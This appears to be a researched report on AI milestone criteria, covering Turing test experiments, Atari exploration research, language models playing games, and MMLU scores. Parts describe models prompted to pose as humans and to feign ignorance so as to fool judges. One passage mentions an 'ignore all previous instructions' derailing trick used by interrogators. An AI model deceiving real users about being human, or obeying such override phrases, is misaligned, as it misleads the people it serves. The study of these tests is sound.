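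The prize had begun with much easier rules. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass an open conversation test, so they limited each program to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". They recruited judges with no special expertise in computer science through a newspaper advertisement. Faulty equipment cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

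Joseph Weintraub's program won, with "whimsical conversation" as its topic. It worked much like ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and turns the user's sentences back into questions. Its replies often made no sense, which could pass for whimsy. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both as trickery.

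Five of the ten judges took this program for a person, a share that would later have earned a silver medal, although computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people. The scoring may have caused a few of the mistakes. The organisers had told the judges that at least two participants were human, and after the equipment failure exactly two were, so a judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a person. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced the error in only two cases. Either way, fooling half the judges meant little because they were amateurs who could not ask awkward questions.

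Metaculus's administrators have ruled out such an easy test. They noted that judges in past Loebner contests had given the chatbots Winograd schemas, which suggests the judges knew where chatbots were weak. They therefore read the silver criterion as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". They did not say how much such a judge must know. An AI researcher clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a daily chatbot user does.

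### Talking to one stranger at a time

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run most of the recent experiments. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they invited the public to a website where each player talked to one partner and then guessed whether it was human. Players judged GPT-4, with the best of several prompts, to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA, 20% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for real people. Players who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machines.

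A controlled repeat gave similar figures. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), after conversations of up to five minutes, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass, but 50% isn't a meaningful threshold when the judge has only one partner, because a judge who calls everybody human would give every chatbot 100%. People still judged GPT-4 to be human 13 percentage points less often than actual humans.

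A much larger game used the same design with only two minutes of chat. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that the game's 1.5 million players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

Choosing the questions seems to help people tell humans from AIs. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from transcripts of earlier conversations whether the witness was a human or an AI. These readers did worse than the interrogators who had held the conversations, and worse than chance overall. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better when judging the same transcripts.

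### GPT-4.5 against a real person

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026, first released in 2025) used Turing's original three-party design. The interrogator messages a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, knowing that exactly one is human, and then says which. Random guessing would give the machine a win rate of 50%, so that is the baseline for judging its results. The design is also harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare its answers with a real person's. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

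The interrogators were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. A round lasted at most five minutes, and no message could exceed 300 characters. A typical conversation had about eight messages, so the interrogator had time to ask each witness roughly four questions. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

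Jones and Bergen used two prompts for the language models. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied recent news and facts that the human participants would know, such as the students' course schedule. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They delayed each reply according to the length of the messages so the models did not answer too fast.

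The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. LLaMa is Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
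| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They rejected it far more often than chance would predict, so random guessing cannot explain the results for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. In both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than the people it competed with. With only the plain prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

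Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a person because an interrogator can only compare a witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk. A real person who writes formally may be a poor match for the interrogator's idea of how people talk, while a model playing an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang may be a good one. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play that character.

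Most interrogators did not press the witness very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing a language model, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. Jones and Bergen caution that these moves may not have caused the higher accuracy, since the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway.

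Every system in the table fooled the undergraduates less often than it fooled the Prolific workers. The undergraduates shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about slang or places to have lunch. They still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human more than two-thirds of the time.

### More time, and another language

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. Conversations ran to about 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games with Prolific workers, so the extra ten minutes may have helped the interrogators somewhat, but they still could not reliably pick out the person. GPT-5 won less often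 than GPT-4.5 had, which the change of model or the longer time may explain, since both changed together.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for a machine. They reasoned that language models have seen much less Finnish than English, and that everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In May 2026 they had 36 volunteers from a university's participant list question a fellow volunteer and ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. In a plan registered beforehand, they predicted that the judges would beat chance.

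In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the result does not differ significantly from guessing. But with so few judges, the test could easily have missed a real ability to spot the machine. The 33 definite verdicts are compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

Judges asked only about five questions on average while also answering someone else's, so the games may not have involved more questioning than a Loebner round, even though they lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The software also gave ChatGPT the length of the person's answer and instructed it to match, which removed length as a clue.

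The judges' written reasons show where they went wrong. They most often asked about memories, tastes and feelings, which helped a little. When they judged by language style, they did worse than chance. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two. The dropped commas and shortened words usually came from ChatGPT. Questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models worked best, but there were only 24 of them and the advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

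None of these published experiments used the judges the Metaculus administrators had in mind. Jones and Bergen suggest future tests with AI experts or psychologists, with practice and feedback, and with rewards for correct verdicts. The closest experiment is a 2025 test that Segersven ran among rock climbers, who are experts in their sport, though not in AI. The language model got the slang and the facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

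### Does the test reward hiding ability?

A judge who knows what machines can do will be suspicious of a witness who knows too much. At the first Loebner contest, in 1991, three judges took Cynthia Clay, one of the two human witnesses, for a computer after she talked about Shakespeare. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about him. Worswick made a similar complaint, that a witness who gives the exact population of Norway seems less human than one who has no idea, though "no idea" is neither an intelligent nor a useful answer.

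To pass as human, language models must hide far more knowledge than Mitsuku did. In the 2026 study, interrogators who judged a witness human because it lacked knowledge that "any AI should know" were among the most accurate. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. On this view, a very capable system could fail only because nobody had taught it to act ignorant, and its failure would not be evidence about its abilities.

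A pass may be equally uninformative, because if interrogators mostly make small talk, a system can win without showing that it can reason. Several people judged ELIZA, rather than the real person, to be the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Such expectations go out of date. Once judges learn that chatbots can drop commas, they will stop taking a dropped comma as a sign of a human, and the same model might then fail.

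Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks cannot explain a win in the three-party test, though a superficial slip can cause a loss. To win, the machine must, in at least half of its games, seem more human than a real person answering the same interrogator. Segersven and Henttonen add that fluent conversation takes more competence than critics of the test acknowledge, because a speaker needs the unstated knowledge that people normally acquire by living in a community. Pretending ignorance also takes knowledge, since a machine that claims not to know Norway's population has to judge correctly that most people don't know it.

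The reply is convincing for a long conversation with a judge who keeps looking for weaknesses, because a program would eventually run out of tricks, but it is much less convincing for four questions about someone's weekend. Real people don't reveal much intelligence in such a conversation either, so it isn't very hard to seem more human than they do.

GPT-4.5 did badly with the plain prompt, so Bergen suggested that models can appear human but may not be good at working out how to do so. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the pass. Every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and a model without any would fail trivially by admitting that it is an AI. A developer could also train the behaviour into the model instead of prompting for it.

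The Finnish experiment weakens Bergen's suggestion, at least for newer models. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to write the prompt. It recommended short replies, unfinished sentences, occasional inconsistency and a poor memory, and advised against lists and balanced arguments. They used this text, adding only the rule about length. ChatGPT's text included most of what the San Diego researchers had arrived at through testing.

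Aguirre wanted evidence of general competence, so humanlikeness is an odd thing to require. A system that solves problems well but cannot pretend to be a student would fail his question, even though pretending has little to do with general competence. Under the adversarial reading, passing is better evidence of competence because informed judges would ask questions that expose narrow ability, but a capable system that is bad at pretending would still fail.

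### Would GPT-4.5 have won silver?

The three-party experiments share the Loebner Prize's basic design but differ from it in other respects.

| | Time with each pair | Judges | To pass | Best result for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner final, 2018 | 25 minutes | Four, reasonably well informed on Metaculus's reading | Fool two of the four | Bronze for Mitsuku |
| Jones and Bergen, first study | 5 minutes | 284 students and online workers | Win rate not significantly below 50% | GPT-4.5, 73% |
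| Jones and Bergen, longer study | 15 minutes | 205 online workers | Win rate not significantly below 50% | GPT-5, 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | 36 volunteers | Judges not significantly better than chance | ChatGPT 5.2, 16 of 33 definite verdicts |

The pass rule is the easiest difference to deal with. Suppose that each of four judges independently picks the machine with probability *p*. The chance that at least two of them do so is

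1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

GPT-4.5's 73% gives it a 94% chance of winning silver against judges like the students and online workers. GPT-5's 59% gives 81%. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt, at 36%, would have won a little less than half the time. But ELIZA, at 23%, would also have won silver in nearly a quarter of contests, which is a reason to take Aguirre's word "reliably" seriously and to doubt that a single medal would prove much.

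By the same formula, judges must pick a system over a real person about 68% of the time for it to win nine contests out of ten. If the criterion is taken literally, a system must therefore be more convincing than most people to win silver reliably. GPT-4.5 reached that level in the five-minute games, but GPT-5 did not in the longer ones.

Longer games may help the judges, but it is unclear how much. A Loebner round lasted five times as long as a game in the first study. Tripling the length of the games lowered LLaMa's win rate with Prolific workers from 65% to 56%, which is not below chance. The number of questions may matter more, and in both longer experiments the judges asked far fewer than a judge could ask in 25 minutes of steady questioning.

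The verdict then depends on the judges. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In "friendly conversation", an ordinary person chats with the system and notices nothing odd. In "aggressive probing", an AI expert tries to find what the system lacks. Rapaport thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a model has passed "the" Turing test, because there are many such tests, and better to ask whether it passes consistently, with many judges. The 2025 study is mostly friendly conversation, but the administrators' wording describes something close to aggressive probing.

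It is uncertain how much better an informed judge would do. In 2023, players who knew more about language models did better, as did interrogators in 2025 who tried to derail the model. But in the three-party studies, neither knowledge of language models nor regular use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. In Finland, 83% of the people who signed up already used language models, and the judges still did no better than chance. People who use a chatbot to write emails, though, have had no reason to learn how to detect one. An expert with a list of questions that current models fail might be harder to fool, but a developer could train a model in advance to handle those questions.

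Some people regard the five-minute study as decisive because Turing mentioned five minutes. He predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* points out that this was a forecast, not his rule for passing. It would also be a lenient rule, since GPT-4.5 met it with the plain prompt and ELIZA missed it by less than three percentage points among the Prolific workers. One participant in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to saying, based on the study, that AI had passed.

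No language model has yet been shown to meet Aguirre's conversation criterion as Metaculus reads it, but on a looser reading, with ordinary people as judges, GPT-4.5 met it by a wide margin in 2025. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the stricter test is far out of reach for a model prepared for it, and newer models than those tested have since come out. But there is no contest to test them, since the Loebner Prize no longer exists and companies have little reason to compete for a prize like it.

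Forecasters have tended to expect a pass fairly soon. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024 with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, is about a stricter test, the subject of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In October 2025 forecasters put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85%. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) defines a separate test, which forecasters at that time expected an AI to pass in May 2029.

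## Why did an Atari game outlast the other criteria?

By 2018 a specialist program had visited every room on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it could do nothing else and took the equivalent of ten months of continuous play, while Aguirre allowed 100 hours. Language models could do many other things and had very probably been trained on walkthroughs of the game, but well into 2025 they were bad at interpreting a screen and acting on it.

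### Why rare rewards defeat trial and error

Before language models, researchers mostly used reinforcement learning to train programs to play video games. A program starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, and whenever its score rises, training makes the actions that led to the increase more likely. This works well in *Breakout*, where a program playing at random hits the ball and scores within seconds.

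In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player first scores by picking up a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, leap to a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to the key. Until a program does all of this by luck, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that DQN, the DeepMind program that reached human-level scores on many Atari games in 2015, still had no points in this game after 200 million frames of play.

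Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a program acting at random finds the first key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million. Atari programs normally take one step, a choice of action, every four frames, and the game runs at 60 frames a second. Aguirre's 100 hours are 21.6 million frames (100 × 3,600 × 60), or 5.4 million steps. A random player would leave the first room perhaps once or twice in that time, with 23 rooms still to find.

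The first level is also hard for a program that has learned to collect points as soon as it can, because it uses its keys too early. The level has six doors and four keys. Any key opens any door, but each works only once, and the room that ends the level is behind two doors. The player must therefore leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately.

Researchers responded by rewarding novelty as well as points. Burda and colleagues used two neural networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output on screens that the game-playing program has seen. The predictions are poor on unfamiliar screens and improve with repetition, so they gave the program a bonus equal to the error. The program then earns a reward for entering a new room even if the room contains no points. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms,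 but it did not learn to save its keys and only rarely found the way out of the level, by chance. Once it had collected the points it knew how to get, it repeatedly jumped back and forth over a skull, presumably because dangerous moments are rare in its experience and so kept earning the bonus.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued that a program rewarded with novelty bonuses uses up the bonus along the path to a promising place, wanders off, and then has no incentive to go back. If it does try to go back, the random actions it takes to explore tend to kill it on the way. Their program keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns there without experimenting, then tries random moves and adds any new place to the archive. In a second phase, a neural network learns from the best runs to play reliably when the game is made slightly unpredictable.

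### One hundred hours in frames

In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points without game-specific help, compared with 4,753 for an average person. With hand-written detectors that identified the room, the player's position and the keys from the screen, it finished all three levels and averaged 1.7 million points, above the human record of 1.2 million.

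Neither version came close to meeting the time limit. Ecoffet and colleagues let the program explore for one or two billion frames and then trained the network for another ten billion. The table converts the published training runs into hours. The 2016 row comes from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, which tested an earlier novelty bonus.

| System | Frames of play | Hours at 60 frames a second | Multiple of Aguirre's limit | Result |
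|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 200 million | 930 | 9 | No points |
| Novelty bonus, 2016 | 50 million | 230 | 2.3 | 15 rooms |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 1.6 billion | 7,400 | 74 | All 24 rooms, in one run |
| Go-Explore with detectors, 2020 | 11 billion | 51,000 | 510 | All three levels finished |
| Go-Explore without detectors, 2020 | 12 billion | 56,000 | 560 | 43,791 points |

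Twelve billion frames is more than six years of continuous play. These totals cover whole training runs, so a program may have seen its last new room much earlier. But the program that came closest to the limit, in 2016, used more than twice the allowed amount of play and still missed nine rooms. Without the novelty bonus, the same kind of program saw two rooms.

Go-Explore fits the question's wording poorly for another reason. During exploration, it returned to earlier places in the game by restoring saved states of the simulated console, which a player can't do with a joystick. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that plays its way back instead. It averaged about 98,000 points, so restoring saved states was not essential, but the versions that did so did not explore using only the standard controls.

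Even a much faster learner of this kind would have failed the "unified" clause. A network that turns Atari screens into joystick moves cannot hold a conversation or take an exam. Joining it to a language model would produce a collection of specialist parts, which Aguirre wanted to exclude.

Progress on the game then slowed. In February 2021 Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked for the best score that a program without game-specific knowledge would have reached two years later. The median of the 35 forecasts was 1.08 million, but the question resolved at 43,791, a score Ecoffet and colleagues had published before it opened. Researchers had probably lost interest, because programs had already outscored people, which was the usual goal, and few laboratories had a reason to work on reaching the same rooms in a hundredth of the time.

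Despite the slow progress, forecasters still thought quick learning was possible. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) set a limit of 30 minutes of play (108,000 frames), and at one point the median date among its 61 forecasters was January 2026. Learning from scratch still takes an enormous amount of play, however. In Cornelisse (2026), *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, a program trained this way on another hard exploration game needed 20 billion steps to earn 71% of the possible reward.

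### Language models at the controls

Language models can learn from a written walkthrough where the keys are, which doors to leave shut and how the rooms connect. Discovering all this by trial and error takes billions of frames. They still have to read the screen and time the jumps, and in 2025 they did both badly.

In January 2025, koratkar (2025) tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser by looking at it, on a home-made platform game. The game was meant to be about as complex as the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but was redrawn so that Operator could recognise the objects. Operator gave up after seven minutes, then finished with four hints and about three more minutes. At one point it was climbing a ladder correctly but stopped because it could not see itself move.

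koratkar concluded that the Atari criterion was now satisfied in its original intention, while conceding that the real game's graphics and the precision of its movements seemed far beyond Operator. That concession undermines the conclusion. Aguirre required the system to play from the screen image, and the home-made game had removed most of that difficulty. *TextAtari* (2025) avoids it in another way, by describing the screens of 23 Atari games, *Montezuma's Revenge* among them, to language models in words. It may be a good test of planning, but a high score on it would not count towards the criterion either.

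By the autumn of 2026 language models were finishing long and difficult games. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously deadly dungeon game. In January Kenny had watched language models struggle with a hand-built harness, the software that connects a model to a game. In September Astra wrote its own harness, nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third, after 37,140 turns.

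Astra also completed *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in a run by the enthusiast CozyBlaze. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* notes that AI systems had recently been losing at chess on the Atari 2600, the console on which researchers play *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a 141-hour test in *Minecraft*, Astra got further than any other system but spent several hours farming potatoes after an explosion, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) later reported that four copies of a Google model had killed the dragon at the end of the game, taking 27 hours and 14 minutes and dying 605 times.

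These games are harder than *Montezuma's Revenge* in most respects. They need longer plans, and *Minecraft* generates a new world for every run, so no walkthrough gives the route. But each run departed from Aguirre's conditions. NetHack runs in a text terminal and waits for the player's move. CozyBlaze's setup gave Astra the player's coordinates along with screenshots, according to the technology site tbreak. The Gemini agents wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through a software library, instead of using a keyboard or mouse. These agents could very probably learn an Atari game too, but none of these runs shows one steering a character by sight from moment to moment.

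The investor Joey Krug reported a more direct attempt in September 2026, in which Astra played *Montezuma's Revenge* itself. The model paused during play to reason, and Krug doubted whether the run met the detailed criteria, which don't make clear what counts as learning or whether a player may pause.

### Can a model learn a game it has read about?

Aguirre required a system to "learn" the game. He was presumably thinking of a program that starts with no information about keys or skulls, as DQN did. A language model has already learned about both before it receives the first screen, and it may also have memorized the map.

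The question's wording gives little support for disqualifying a model because it trained on texts about Montezuma's Revenge. Aguirre limited the number of SAT exams in the training data but set no limit on texts about the game, so a reader can reasonably infer that he allowed them. People also learn games from guides, and we still say they have learned to play. Kenny thinks NetHack tests models well because a player may know the right move and still fail to make it. Earlier models could explain NetHack's dangers and then walk into them. Similarly, a model that has read a walkthrough of Montezuma's Revenge still has to learn how far the character jumps and when the skull turns round.

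But reading about *Montezuma's Revenge* beforehand removes the exploration that made the game famous. Burda and colleagues put programs that learn from recordings of expert play in a separate category for this reason. Some of those programs had matched human experts by 2018, while programs without such help had found about half the rooms. A walkthrough gives less direct help than a recording because it contains no joystick moves, but it also shows where to go next. The criterion was meant to test whether a system could explore an unfamiliar place, and a model that has read about the game can pass without showing that it can.

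Astra went further in NetHack, where Kenny let it consult reference material, including the game's source code, as it played. Aguirre's rule allows only visual input, so consulting the source code of *Montezuma's Revenge* during play would be hard to defend, though having read a guide beforehand is not.

Other tests guard against prior knowledge more carefully. The programmer vjeux offers $10,000 for an AI that can win *Gambonanza*, a recent chess-like game, and reserves the right to choose another game if strategies for this one turn up in training data. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes a similar standard, proposed by researchers, under which a system would learn a game it had never seen in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. The article describes this as far beyond current systems, but that assessment soon became outdated.

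In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on a set of turn-based, game-like puzzles that the solver has not seen before and that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model carry its own notes forward, and 99.9% with another harness. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. These results are much better evidence of learning than completing a famous 1984 game would be, but they do not settle Aguirre's question because his criterion specifies that game.

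### Stopping the clock

A language model takes seconds or minutes to decide on a move, so whoever runs it usually pauses the game while it decides. tbreak reports that in the *Portal* run, Astra played for roughly two hours in an experiment that lasted almost 24 hours. It made 3,336 tool calls, so each call took up about 26 seconds of real time on average, for about two seconds of play.

Aguirre's limit is "the equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that time when the game is frozen doesn't count. By that measure, the *Portal* run would use two of the 100 hours. Even if wall-clock time counted, it would use only 24. A model playing at the same pace would then have about eight hours of actual play to find the 24 rooms, which is not much but might be enough for a model that already knows the way.

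Pausing the game is also not new. The Atari emulator that researchers use advances only when the program sends its next action, so the game paused between actions for every program in the table. The programs chose their actions so quickly that nobody noticed the pauses. An objection to pausing would therefore also apply to the research available to Aguirre when he wrote the criterion.

The phrase "standard controls" is a little harder to apply, since the original console had no pause button. It most naturally refers to the joystick and its moves, and excludes actions like restoring a saved position. A model that plays with pauses still sends only those moves, but it avoids the time pressure that makes up a large part of the difficulty for a person. A student who could freeze the screen before every jump would also find the skull much easier to get past, so a paused run is weaker evidence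 of the everyday competence that Aguirre wanted to detect.

Pausing also becomes impractical if the model decides as often as the older programs did. With 15 choices per second of play and 26 seconds to make each one, an hour of play would take about 16 days. The model must plan several moves at a time or write a small program to carry them out, as Astra did in NetHack. Aguirre's text doesn't forbid this, and a system that writes its own program is arguably as unified as one that plays unaided. But if the program read the character's position from the console's memory, the system would no longer be playing from the screen.

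Cost probably wouldn't stop a large AI company from attempting the full 100 hours. The *Portal* run would have cost $571 at OpenAI's usual prices, or about $286 per hour of play. At that rate, 100 hours would cost less than $30,000 and take about 50 days. That is a lot of money for an enthusiast but very little for a company that spends billions on training, and a model that knew the map would probably need only a fraction of that amount.

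## What did the harder "general AI" question demand, and how much of it has been met?

Barnett kept the structure of Aguirre's question but chose harder tests. According to Manifold's copy of the text, a single unified system has to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979, or something equivalent, by following written instructions;
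- average at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and score at least 75% in each of its 57 subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

Barnett opened the question in August 2020, but some of its wording is newer. The MMLU paper came out that September, and the text describes the car kit as "circa-2021". The text no longer includes the 75% minimum. Alvin Ånestrand, who writes about AI forecasts, still quoted it in a February 2025 post that Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting AGI* reproduces, but Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the Metaculus page from March 2026, has only the 90% average. Manifold's copy still shows the minimum, although its market settles the same way as Metaculus, so a trader who reads only that page may be waiting for a condition that no longer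 applies. Metaculus still had the question open in December 2026.

### Two hours of hard questions

Barnett was clearer than Aguirre about the judges. They must ask "interesting and difficult questions, designed to advantage human participants" and try to expose the machine, so small talk would not count. He was less clear about what counts as a pass. He didn't specify how many judges there must be or what share of them the machine must fool, and he left Metaculus's administrators to decide whether a test was well designed. He also asked for a system that passes "reliably" but accepted a single demonstration. One demonstration is presumably enough, since that wording is more specific.

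Barnett came to regard the definition as out of date. In a comment on *Barnettian AGI*, a post that lists proposed definitions of AGI, he recommended the 2022 Metaculus question about a long, informed, adversarial Turing test instead. In that test, the judges and human participants must all be experts on current AI, and the machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the people. The judges are severe, but the pass mark is lenient because, with five human participants, the machine would have to outdo only one of them in the eyes of half the judges.

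The 2020 test is harder than a text-only one because the conversation can include images and audio. A judge could send a photograph of a cluttered desk and ask what is odd about it, or ask for a voice message in reply. A machine that could only type would be easy to tell from a person who answers with a photograph. Any machine would also have to keep its invented life consistent for two hours.

The experiments with GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 were all in writing and shorter than two hours, so none meets this criterion. An ordinary commercial model would probably fail regardless of its ability, because a judge could ask for something its safety training makes it refuse, and a stock refusal would reveal that it's an AI. A developer would have to prepare a special version for the test. It's hard to tell how far off a pass is, because nobody seems to be trying.

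### The average over 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of 15,908 questions from practice exams, university courses and textbooks, in subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, with 69% in its best subject and 26% in its worst. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%.

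Hendrycks and colleagues put expert-level accuracy on MMLU at about 89.8%. They used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where they knew it (around 87% for the US medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess elsewhere. But the people who excel at the medical exam are not the ones who excel at the law exam, so the figure describes a panel of specialists. Barnett's threshold is slightly above it, which weakens his claim that "at least some humans" can complete every test. *Barnettian AGI* similarly objects that nearly all the definitions it lists are too narrow to define general intelligence because most people would fail them. That objection fits MMLU better than it fits the model car, which a patient hobbyist can build.

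Language models passed the average in 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists 92.3% for o1-preview, the company's first model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and 90.8% for its successor, o1. *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public testing code, lists 90.8% and 91.8% for the same two models. The two sources differ by a point or more for each model, but all four scores exceed 90%. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 93.3% at its highest setting.

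Outside researchers confirm this. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on 1,000 randomly chosen MMLU questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.0%, GPT-5 93.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.5%, with a sampling error of about ±1.5 points. The study also reworded the instructions, which raised the score of Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, from 68.9% to 79.4% but changed GPT-5's by only 0.1 points.

Barnett asked for the mean across subjects, which gives every subject equal weight, however many questions it has. A random sample of questions gives larger subjects more weight. GPT-5 would fall below the threshold only if the two averages differed by more than three points, which is unlikely, so the criterion as it now stands is met.

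Leading developers have moved on from MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU scores for these companies' current models, though India's Sarvam-105B has a reported score of 90.6%. *MMLU Pro*, a page by the testing firm Vals AI on a harder successor test, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first at 92.38%. Vals AI no longer runs that test on new models because it is also saturated.

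### Every subject, and a faulty answer key

The 75% minimum was harder to meet than the required average, mainly because of mistakes in MMLU. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Ong and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. The experts looked for questions that lacked necessary context, had answer options garbled in copying, had no right answer or several, or had the wrong answer marked as correct. From this sample, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

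In Virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. One answer in the key was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. The key was wrong for roughly a third of the questions, so a model that always answered correctly could score no more than about 70%, below the 75% minimum.

The table shows the best score among ten leading models from 2024 in each of five subjects, on all the questions and on the sound ones alone.

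| Subject | Best score, all questions | Best score, sound questions only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virology | 60% | 93% |
| College Chemistry | 65% | 76% |
| Professional Law | 75% | 77% |
| Logical Fallacies | 93% | 100% |
| Human Sexuality | 94% | 98% |

The errors explain the whole shortfall in Virology but not in the next two subjects. Even on error-free questions, none of the ten models reached 75% in all five subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, with 73% in College Chemistry and more than 75% in the rest. These samples contain at most 100 questions each, so a gap of two points means little, but most of the models were well short in law or chemistry and had real weaknesses there in 2024.

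Later models have probably overcome these weaknesses. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects, but it showed figures for only seven, too few to check the minimum. But more knowledge can't make up for errors in the Virology answer key. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on a different, harder virology test, while scores on MMLU's biology subjects levelled off well below 100%. It suggests that saturation and errors in the data are the reasons. So a system could know more virology than virologists and still fail Barnett's original criterion.

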